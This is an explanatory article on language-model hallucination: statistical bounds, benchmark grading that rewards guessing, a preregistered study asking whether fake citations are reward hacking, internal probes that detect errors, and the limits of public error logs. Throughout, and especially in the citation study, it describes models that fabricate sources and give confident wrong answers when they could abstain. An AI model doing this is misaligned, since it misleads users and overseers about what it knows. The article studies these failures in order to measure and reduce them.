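The argument about pretraining compares writing a valid text with judging whether a text is valid. Suppose that plausible texts consist of a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and that the training data contain no errors. To create the judging task, mix texts from the training data half and half with errors picked at random. Any language model can then serve as a judge, which accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

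err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to accepted texts and their actual share of the training distribution. It is a measure of poor calibration.

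The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half mixture. An error that the judge wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Valid texts that the judge wrongly rejects also lead to errors. If they make up a large share of the training distribution, a calibrated model must assign about the same share of its probability to rejected texts. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total probability within that share, so the rest of the share goes to errors.

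Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data and the model never abstains. A model that has learned only what dates look like gives each day a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The judge therefore misclassifies the valid half of the mixture, so err_iiv is 1/2, and δ is zero because the judge accepts nothing. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

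Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would lower the average penalty that training minimizes.

Kalai and colleagues build on a method of Alan Turing's to estimate, from the training data, how many birthdays are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in a large sample appear exactly once, about 20% of further draws from the same source would be about people who are not in the sample. A base model can only guess those dates, so it should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The errors need not be about the people who appear once, since their number is used only to estimate how many are missing.

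The word "about" covers several corrections. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N is the number of examples, and |E| is 364 for birthdays. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, while a billion guarantee about 19%. The bound also assumes facts without any pattern, so that nobody could work out one birthday from another.

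This explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. Nearly all capitals appear many times in the training data, so the share that appears once is close to zero, and so is the minimum error rate set by the bound. The bound does not explain the invented references that fill the registers of court filings and research papers. Published works usually appear in journals, on authors' websites and in other papers' reference lists, so the bound would be low for them too. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

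An older type of language model, which predicts each word from the previous two, is a simple example of how a model's design can cause errors. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If both openings are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

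Models also make errors about facts they can state correctly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, each followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. In one example, the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, given that the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model may still pick Einstein because his name often appears with that theory. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many of these errors even when they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly, so missing knowledge can't fully explain the errors.

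Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that were more frequent in the training data. The experiment is better evidence for this than their theorem, which assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates. That is close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive clue.

### Grading that rewards guessing

The bound applies to base models, before post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid all errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator and otherwise replying "I don't know". By their inequality, such a program would have a large δ, so it would imitate its training text poorly. Post-training can teach a model to abstain even if this makes it a poorer imitation of that text. A product with web search may also find a birthday that the model never learned.

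Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the errors that remain. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, designs and training methods, and most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so guessing earns a higher score on average. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still scores higher when the search finds nothing.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

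The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. The one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience sets this threshold at 50%. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9, and a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, an error that the Nature version corrects.

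For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues tested a way to reduce errors on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answered each question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

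| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer seeking a higher accuracy ranking would have a reason not to use it. When the question stated a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, the check raised all four scores, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. It also raised them slightly under instructions to always guess, but in that case the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result provides little evidence about abstention.

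Stating the penalty made models abstain more, but not enough. Without the check, all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The experiment shows how accuracy scores can discourage a developer from reducing errors. It doesn't show that these scores made the models overconfident, because nobody trained the same model under two grading rules. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they first published the argument, and a developer can penalize wrong answers in its own training regardless of what outside benchmarks reward. The remedy is easier to apply to tests than to conversations, since users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

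### Proofs that no model is right about everything

Kalai and colleagues consider false answers avoidable, because a model can abstain. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) used the theory of computation to argue the opposite, proving that any computable language model must fail on some inputs, whatever its design or training data.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give a version of the proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

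Mohsin and colleagues also state that the correct answers can be defined so that every model fails infinitely often. Their printed proof does not establish this, because it matches question k to a model by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the construction again guarantees only one failure per model. Taking the models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on would repair the proof, because every model appears infinitely often in that order.

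Another of their proofs uses a more natural question, whether a given computer program will ever finish running. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could add a list of corrections and get a program that is always right, which is impossible. Any model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

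These proofs have little to do with most logged errors. The first defines the truth to contradict the models, and the one about programs doesn't allow the model to abstain. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer.

They also do not imply any particular error rate, because people may very rarely ask any of the questions in an infinite set. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly fails on infinitely many questions, but gives a wrong answer only about once in a million times.

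Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that some training method can push the probability of error as close to zero as one likes, given enough correct training data drawn from the same distribution as the questions people will ask. Their proof uses a program that memorizes the answers to short questions and returns a blank for any question it has not stored.

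That program would be useless in practice. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that it can be huge. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character strings of 26 letters and a space. Their result shows that the impossibility proofs can't explain why a particular model is wrong 5% or 50% of the time, but it doesn't mean that real models will become nearly free of error.

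### An experiment on invented citations

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether post-training encourages fabrication. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. If raters prefer answers with sources but don't check the sources, training could reward invented citations as much as real ones.

Naboulsi registered the predictions and planned analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure works, and a third had no correct citation. The main experiment used twelve open-weight models: three base models and three later training stages of each. Every model answered every question under four sets of instructions, which produced 43,200 answers. Software looked up the citations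 in databases, and a language model with web search reviewed doubtful ones.

The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation:

| Models | No added instruction | Asked for citations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.04% | 0.77% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.18% | 73.70% | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Among post-trained models, asking for citations produced about 28 points more fabrication than asking for a long answer.

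The low rate for base models doesn't show that they were careful, because they seldom cited anything. One gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers. When Naboulsi added three more models, the gap between the change in post-trained models and the change in base models was still 41.5 points, but the rate for one of the added models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it was asked for citations. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise among post-trained models than for the fall among base models.

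Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for obscure works, because a real answer exists but the model has probably not memorized it. Fabrication on these questions did rise, from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but not significantly more than on questions about well-known works. The study could easily have missed such a difference with twelve models, but it had a better chance of finding one with fifteen, and the estimated rise was then slightly smaller for obscure works.

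Most of the rise had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. This is hard to explain by rewards, because the stages that use preferences or rewards come later. However, a separate test showed that a crude reward could favor the behavior. A program that scored answers only on surface features of their citations rated post-trained answers above base ones 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52%, so the program was mostly rewarding the number of citations.

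The percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect. In a check against labels by Naboulsi, the only human rater, the software found 78% of the invented citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were invented. The 47.8-point figure also includes a correction made after the software had wrongly accepted some citations as real. The analysis as registered gives 33.5 points.

Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may instead be better at following instructions. A model that complies with a request for sources but can't look any up will invent some, even if training never rewarded fake ones. Separating these explanations would require changing the reward during training. The study tested no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, so its rates can't be applied to them.

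### Internal signals of a likely error

A model that states a falsehood confidently may still show internal signs of the error. Naboulsi recorded the internal activity of a post-trained model with 8 billion parameters as it wrote citations, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell real citations from invented ones. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random real citation as more likely to be real than a random invented one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen. A probe trained on general true and false statements scored only 0.434 on the same task, no better than chance, so a detector built for one kind of error may fail on another.

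*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared such signals with models' self-reports on tasks that required naming a particular word. Four computed signals, including how much 20 sampled answers varied, distinguished failures from successes with scores from 0.52 to 0.84. Before each attempt, the model rated in words whether it would know the answer, but this rating was not reliably better than chance. The probability it assigned to the reply "Yes" was informative, however, so some information was lost between the model's probabilities and its stated rating.

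A probe may partly be detecting how difficult a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity early in its reasoning added little to a forecast of which questions it would get right, once the forecast accounted for difficulty. That activity could still help distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, where difficulty can't be the explanation. Naboulsi's probe also did much better than a measure of difficulty, but Naboulsi cautions that a readable signal doesn't show that the model knows a citation is fake.

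Learning more facts doesn't by itself teach a model to express doubt. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) followed a language model for classical Chinese through its training. A measure of internal uncertainty based on the model's probabilities rose steadily from 1.21 to 1.50, which the study interprets as growing factual knowledge. On unfamiliar material, the share of answers containing words of doubt stayed between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend. The tracking set had only three items, so this is weak evidence about language models in general, but it fits Kalai and colleagues' view that developers have to reward expressions of doubt to get them.

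## What a list of errors implies about error rates and abilities

A verified entry in an error log proves that a model can make that error, which is enough to refute a claim that it never does. When Marcus and Davis opened their log, someone was claiming in a Twitter thread that ChatGPT's well-known problems had been solved. One new error of a familiar kind would have refuted that claim, even after a hundred right answers.

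*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this difference for harmful outputs, and the same calculation works for false ones. If a procedure for confirming failures gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a confirmed failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of that failure by up to 1/0.05, or 20. A test without failures hardly changes those odds if the failure is rare, because a model that fails once in a million answers will almost certainly pass too.

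How often the model fails is a separate question.

### From entries to error rates

The number of entries in a log is the product of three quantities:

entries = answers given × error rate × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of errors that someone notices, reports and gets recorded. Here are two imaginary systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 100 million | 1 billion |
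| Error rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Errors made | 1 million | 2 million |
| Reporting rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Entries | 10 | 40 |

System B has four times as many entries as System A but a fifth of its error rate. Dividing entries by answers gives one entry per 10 million answers for A and 0.4 for B, so B's error rate appears to be two fifths of A's. This estimate is twice the true figure because B's users report errors twice as often as A's users do.

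Any of the three quantities can change over time, so the falling court counts of 2026 don't by themselves show that models improved. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, cite figures showing that the number of messages ChatGPT handled each day rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later. If its error rate had fallen by three quarters over that year, its users would still have received 44% more wrong answers each day.

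Reporting rates are much harder to determine. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In 12%, the user clearly signalled a problem, and the rest were mixed.

These figures are not reporting rates, since a user who stays silent in the chat may still post a screenshot, and one who complains there may tell nobody else. The failures also include answers that missed the user's goal without containing a false statement. In 63% of all the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so had no chance to object. In longer conversations, users did not complain about 50% of the failures. Even so, people probably report only a tiny share of errors.

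The share probably also depends on the subject. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can check whether the code works. If the same is true of error logs, they will overrepresent errors that users can easily check, compared with errors that take research to find, such as a false detail in a stranger's biography. Even if half the entries in a log concern code, code may account for a smaller share of the model's errors.

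Drug regulators have the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rates of these reports to classify how common a side effect is.

### Retries and clean tests

A contributor who posts a failure may have seen it on the first try or the twentieth. If a model answers a question wrongly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In 100 tries, it is more than 99%. The chances are the same if 20 or 100 people try once each and only those who see a failure post it.

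The number of tries affects how much a failure reveals about the model. On a single try, a model that fails a question half the time is ten times as likely to fail as one that fails it 5% of the time, so a failure is fairly good evidence of a frequent problem. If the contributor was willing to try up to 20 times, the worse model would almost certainly fail at least once, but the better one would have a 64% chance of doing so. A failure is then only 1.6 times as likely with the worse model.

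When the number of prompts is known, a single failure can be evidence of a lower failure rate. Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5% in a test with 520 prompts. Exactly one failure is about seven times as likely at the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would typically fail about five times. An error log would list the one failure but omit the 519 successes.

Tests without any failures can put an upper limit on the error rate. If a model had an error rate of 1%, the chance that it would answer 300 random questions without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If it answers all 300 correctly, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. Kaur gives the exact minimum as 299 tests. More generally, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests, since −ln 0.05 is close to 3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three.

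A run of tests without an error puts only an upper limit on the error rate, and the true rate may be anywhere below it. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with stressing in 1983 that zero observed events do not imply zero risk. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, an error rate of 1% would have meant 26 million wrong answers a day, if each message got one answer. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without an error.

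The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the questions represent those people will ask. A perfect score on 300 questions about capital cities is little evidence of accuracy on case law, and 300 correct runs of one question put an upper bound on the error rate for that question only. Kaur adds that passing must reflect something more general than having learned to pass the test. A model that has memorized the 300 answers would not meet this condition.

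### Estimating the number of failure types

Two independent lists of errors can be used to estimate how many distinct types of failure exist. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. They tag and release some animals, then catch a second group and see what share of it has tags. Software engineers have adapted the method to estimate how many defects remain after several inspectors have searched a design, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts.

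Suppose one collector has found 60 types of failure and another has found 40, with 12 types on both lists. The first collector found 12 of the second's 40 types, or 30%. If the first collector also found 30% of all types, the total is 60/0.3, or 200. The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different types, so about 112 remain undiscovered.

With so few shared types, the estimate is rough. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which used the method to count infections, gives an adjusted formula that works better for small samples:

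(60 + 1)(40 + 1)/(12 + 1) − 1 = 191

The usual 95% confidence interval for this figure runs from about 118 to 265.

The hepatitis study also lists four conditions for the method: the population must be well defined, researchers must be able to match cases reliably, neither list may depend on the other, and every case must have the same chance of getting onto a given list. Chatbot logs meet all four conditions poorly. Models change while people are collecting errors, and raters disagree about whether two errors are of the same type. If one collector uses very narrow types, fewer errors will match and the estimate will be higher.

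Viral posts make the estimate too low because they put the same failures on both lists. Davis and Borji, for instance, both collected errors from Twitter. Suppose the second collector got 6 of the 12 shared types only from tweets that the first had also copied. Without those tweets, the lists would have 60 and 34 types with 6 in common, and the estimate would be 60 × 34/6, or 340. The estimate is also too low when some types are easier to notice than others. Nearly every collector will have an example of miscounted letters, while a subtle legal error may appear on neither list.

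The opposite bias occurs if collectors deliberately skip errors already in another log. The overlap is then too small and the estimate too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of how researchers count cases from hospital and other records, recommends at least three sources, because researchers can't tell from two lists alone how much the lists depend on each other.

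A single log can also provide an estimate if it identifies its contributors. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, describes a formula that estimates the total as the number of types found so far plus Q₁²/(2Q₂), where Q₁ is the number of types found only once and Q₂ is the number found only twice. If a log has 88 types, of which 50 come from one contributor each and 20 from two, the estimate is 88 + 2,500/40, or about 150. This is a lower bound, because types that are very hard to find have little effect on the data.

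None of these totals is an error rate. A model with 200 types of failure that each occur once in a million answers would make far fewer errors than a model with a single type that occurs in one in ten answers.

### From errors to a lack of understanding

In the post that launched their log, Marcus and Davis drew a conclusion about what kind of system ChatGPT was. They thought its errors were "inevitable" because its developers had trained it to pick plausible next words and not to "engage with the meaning of language". Among their examples were its failures to count reliably to four and to do one-digit arithmetic in a simple word problem. As an argument from errors to ability, this has two premises and a conclusion:

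1. ChatGPT makes elementary errors.
2. A system that engaged with meaning would not make them.
3. Therefore ChatGPT does not engage with meaning.

The log supports the claim that ChatGPT made elementary errors in January 2023. However, Marcus and Davis acknowledged that it sometimes got such questions right, so the log is evidence that ChatGPT was unreliable, not that it was completely unable to answer them. It is much harder to defend the claim that a system that engaged with meaning would not make such errors.

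People make elementary errors too. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on something. They seem to expect things to fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the same distinction to machines.

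Sometimes a failure does reveal a lack of competence. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, which might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, his failure was better evidence that he lacked the ability.

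Comparisons with people are also misleading if critics imagine a person who never makes mistakes. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging a nonhuman against an inflated idea of human competence. Using a human comparison group corrects for it. But people's errors can still differ from a model's. When Ken McNamara asked ChatGPT about the USS *Indianapolis*, it conceded a mistake and then immediately repeated it, which people seldom do.

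A model may also fail because of how the question was asked. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe several such obstacles, including task demands unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, researchers can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, which suggests that models have more grammatical ability than their answers show. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts, which are all that a screenshot contains, as its performance.

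Unequal preparation can have the same effect. In one study, people did better than models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they matched or outperformed people.

A model can also make an error because it has used too little computation. An experimental model called Huginn had to fill a gap in a text about someone who makes small lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars. The person needs larger jars, and the missing words name the thing that is too big. After a few internal steps the model favored "jars", but with more steps it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". Anyone who saw only the early answer might have concluded that the model could not work out which object was too big.

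Millière and Rathkopf also describe small models that researchers trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The models developed a general method for the task, but for a while memorized answers interfered with it, so they still made errors on new problems. This is evidence against inferring that a model lacks an ability because it makes errors. It also shows that training a model to predict answers can produce a general method, at least for a narrow mathematical task.

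Some researchers doubt that the distinction between competence and performance suits language models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) notes that people struggle with sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" because they have limited time and memory. It says there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences. Huginn's result shows that extra computation can help with some tasks, but not whether it would help with this one.

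There is also a risk of explaining away every failure. Models did worse at letter-string analogies after researchers shuffled the alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions, which models do badly without tools. That may preserve the claim that models can reason by analogy, but it means admitting that they are weak at counting, one of the weaknesses Marcus and Davis had complained about. To test such a defense, its proponents would have to name the obstacle in advance, remove it and see whether the failure disappears.

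Another reply is that abilities may be uneven. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Models generally did worse on questions that people find harder, but even the best models had no range of easy questions that they reliably answered correctly across the tasks. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. A person who can add 50-digit numbers can be trusted to add 3,913 and 92, but a model that adds 50-digit numbers correctly could still get the smaller sum wrong.

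If abilities are this uneven, an elementary error is poor evidence about how a model will perform on harder tasks. In 2026, for example, Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and ChatGPT miscounted the r's in "cranberry". Unevenness also weakens inferences from success, because a model that solves a hard problem may fail an easy one.

Marcus and Davis distrusted models' successes because a right answer may depend on similar examples in the training data. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues made a related argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). An exam can test a person's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If models misunderstand things in other ways, they can pass the exam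 without grasping the concept.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks each for producing and editing examples. When they had to decide whether something was an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't.

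These results make it hard to treat a correct definition as proof of understanding. They are weaker evidence that the models understood nothing, since the models did much better than chance at recognizing examples. Mancoridis and colleagues also assume that people who can define a concept can use it. This is plausible for rhyme schemes but less so for the sunk cost fallacy, which many people can define but still fail to spot in a Reddit story. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

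The two sides reach different conclusions, but their arguments imply similar tests of competence. Millière and Rathkopf say that a model that looked up sums in a giant table of memorized answers would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle new sums. By their standard, a model with a general method would be competent even if people add differently. Marcus and Davis's worry about memorized answers also implies checking whether success carries over to new cases. A critic who dismisses every right answer as memorized makes their own view impossible to test, as does a defender who blames every wrong answer on the wording.

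One logged failure can't provide that test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single test can neither establish a capacity nor prove its absence. The log alone therefore doesn't show a lack of understanding, although that conclusion might still be true. Marcus and Davis also hoped that the log would help readers judge whether ChatGPT was trustworthy enough for particular uses. That judgment depends on performance and so requires error rates, since someone who needs a correct count gains nothing from a competence that the model fails to use.

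### What a useful entry contains

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 forms and proposed formats for reporting flaws in AI systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Incident Database. Developers told them that repairing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version and how the user reached it, for example through a website or another company's product. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

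Those details help a developer to reproduce a failure. To estimate how often it happens, a log also needs the number of attempts and successes. The minimum is short:

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Exact question, correct answer and date | Checking the error and repeating the question |
| Model version and settings, including search and reasoning | A fair comparison with another model or a later version |
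| Number of runs, with right and wrong answers counted separately | An error rate for this question |
| Number of similar questions tried, including those the model got right | An error rate for this contributor's set of questions |
| Whether the contributor found the error or copied it, with a link | Removing duplicates and judging whether two lists are independent |

Suppose an entry records that a model failed a riddle in 7 of 20 runs, and that the contributor tried 12 riddles and saw the model fail only this one. Readers can then estimate the failure rate for that riddle at 35%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 57%, and can see that the riddle was unusual. Salsman's comments on his riddles contained some of this information.

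The number of runs matters even for models that look excellent. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each for automating medical assessment. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. A contributor who tried such a model once could have recorded either a perfect result or a complete failure.

Some people will give up on longer forms before finishing them. The forms that Longpre and colleagues compared had between 7 and 53 fields. Their own form requires only six and shows further questions when they are relevant. If a log adds required fields, its reporting rate will probably fall, so the number of entries may drop even if the models have not improved.

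Even if every entry were complete, a log would leave out most successes, because people whose first attempt works have little reason to fill in a form. Its maintainers could reduce this bias by asking contributors to register their questions before running them and to report every result. If 30 people each registered ten different questions, they would produce 300 tests with a known number of failures. The error rate would apply only to the kinds of question they asked.

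## How error catalogues are used

Developers can use an error log to check whether a new model repeats an old mistake, even if the log can't supply an error rate. They need only the question, the correct answer and enough runs to rule out luck.

### Tests made from recorded failures

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published Evals, software for testing language models, and invited the public to contribute tests. The company wrote in its announcement, *GPT-4*, that it used Evals to find shortcomings and to prevent regressions, in which a new version fails at something an older one could do. As an example for contributors, it offered ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 had failed.

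OpenAI required each contributed test to contain at least 15 examples of similar failures on tasks that a person could do. It warned that it would probably reject any test on which GPT-4 scored above 90%. Most contributors couldn't use GPT-4 yet, so they had to try their questions on an older model and hope that GPT-4 would fail too. Some contributors whose tests were accepted got access to GPT-4 as a reward.

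The GitHub user hbVLMedia submitted problems to OpenAI that ChatGPT had failed. In one, an ant crawls at 1 centimeter per second along a rubber rope that starts out 1 kilometer long and stretches by another kilometer every second. The question was whether the ant would ever reach the end, but the answer key gave 8.9 × 10⁴³⁴²¹, roughly the number of years the ant would need. OpenAI's reviewer spotted the mismatch, asked for more examples and suggested letting the model reason before answering. OpenAI accepted a revised submission in June 2023.

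Without the review, a model that correctly answered "yes" would have failed. Few contributors got this much help. According to *Prompt to review acceptance criteria for openai/evals PRs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, 462 submissions were open at one point and only a handful had received any feedback.

OpenAI told contributors that its staff "actively review these evals when considering improvements to upcoming models", but gave no example of an improvement that came from one. It also reserved the right to use the contributed data to improve its products, so a test could become training data and no longer be fair. When Ecosyste.ms checked the repository in May 2025, it had not changed since December 2024.

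OpenAI now also tests models on conversations in which users flagged errors. For GPT-6 Astra, it measured whether the model repeated the flagged error and whether it made any error at all. Both measures are necessary because a model can avoid the flagged error but make a new one. OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Like other retests of recorded failures, the comparison may favor the newer model if Sol made many of the flagged errors. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in another test, where it expected older models to do worse because the prompts were designed to make them fail.

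Developers who build products on other companies' models can use the same approach. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests that includes previously observed failures. Software would rerun the tests whenever the model, the instructions or the underlying documents changed.

A test set made only of failures can't detect whether a repair has broken answers the model used to get right. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes a system for retraining small models, therefore pairs each set of failures with a sample of successes 30% to 100% as large. If a repair fixes 20 failures but breaks 15 of the sampled successes, retesting the sample will reveal the new errors.

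*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for failures. It starts from existing test questions and uses a language model to write new ones, either on fresh topics or as small variations on a known failure. The program can search the web and run code to check the correct answers. It then groups similar failures and compares some of them with the closest question that the tested model got right, which helps to show where the problem stops. Public logs of failures lack this comparison. GPT-4o-mini failed 65% of the time in a search that began with questions from MMLU, a popular benchmark, but this is not an ordinary error rate because the program was looking for failures.

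### Training on corrected failures

A developer can also train a model on the problems it failed, together with correct solutions. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Error-Instruct* that this can make a model worse. They collected the problems that three small models failed in the training portions of two mathematics question sets, GSM8K and MATH.

Their own method used GPT-4o to describe each error in a short phrase, group the phrases into types and write new problems of each type. They then showed the small model each new problem as a worked example and counted how many of 100 other problems it solved. The model had previously failed half of those 100 and solved the rest. They trained the model on the most helpful 5% of the new problems (1,500 out of 30,000).

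The table gives average accuracy on six tests:

| Model | Before | Trained on failed problems | Trained on selected new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35.4% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| Mathstral 7B | 52.9% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 32.8% | 47.9% | 57.7% |

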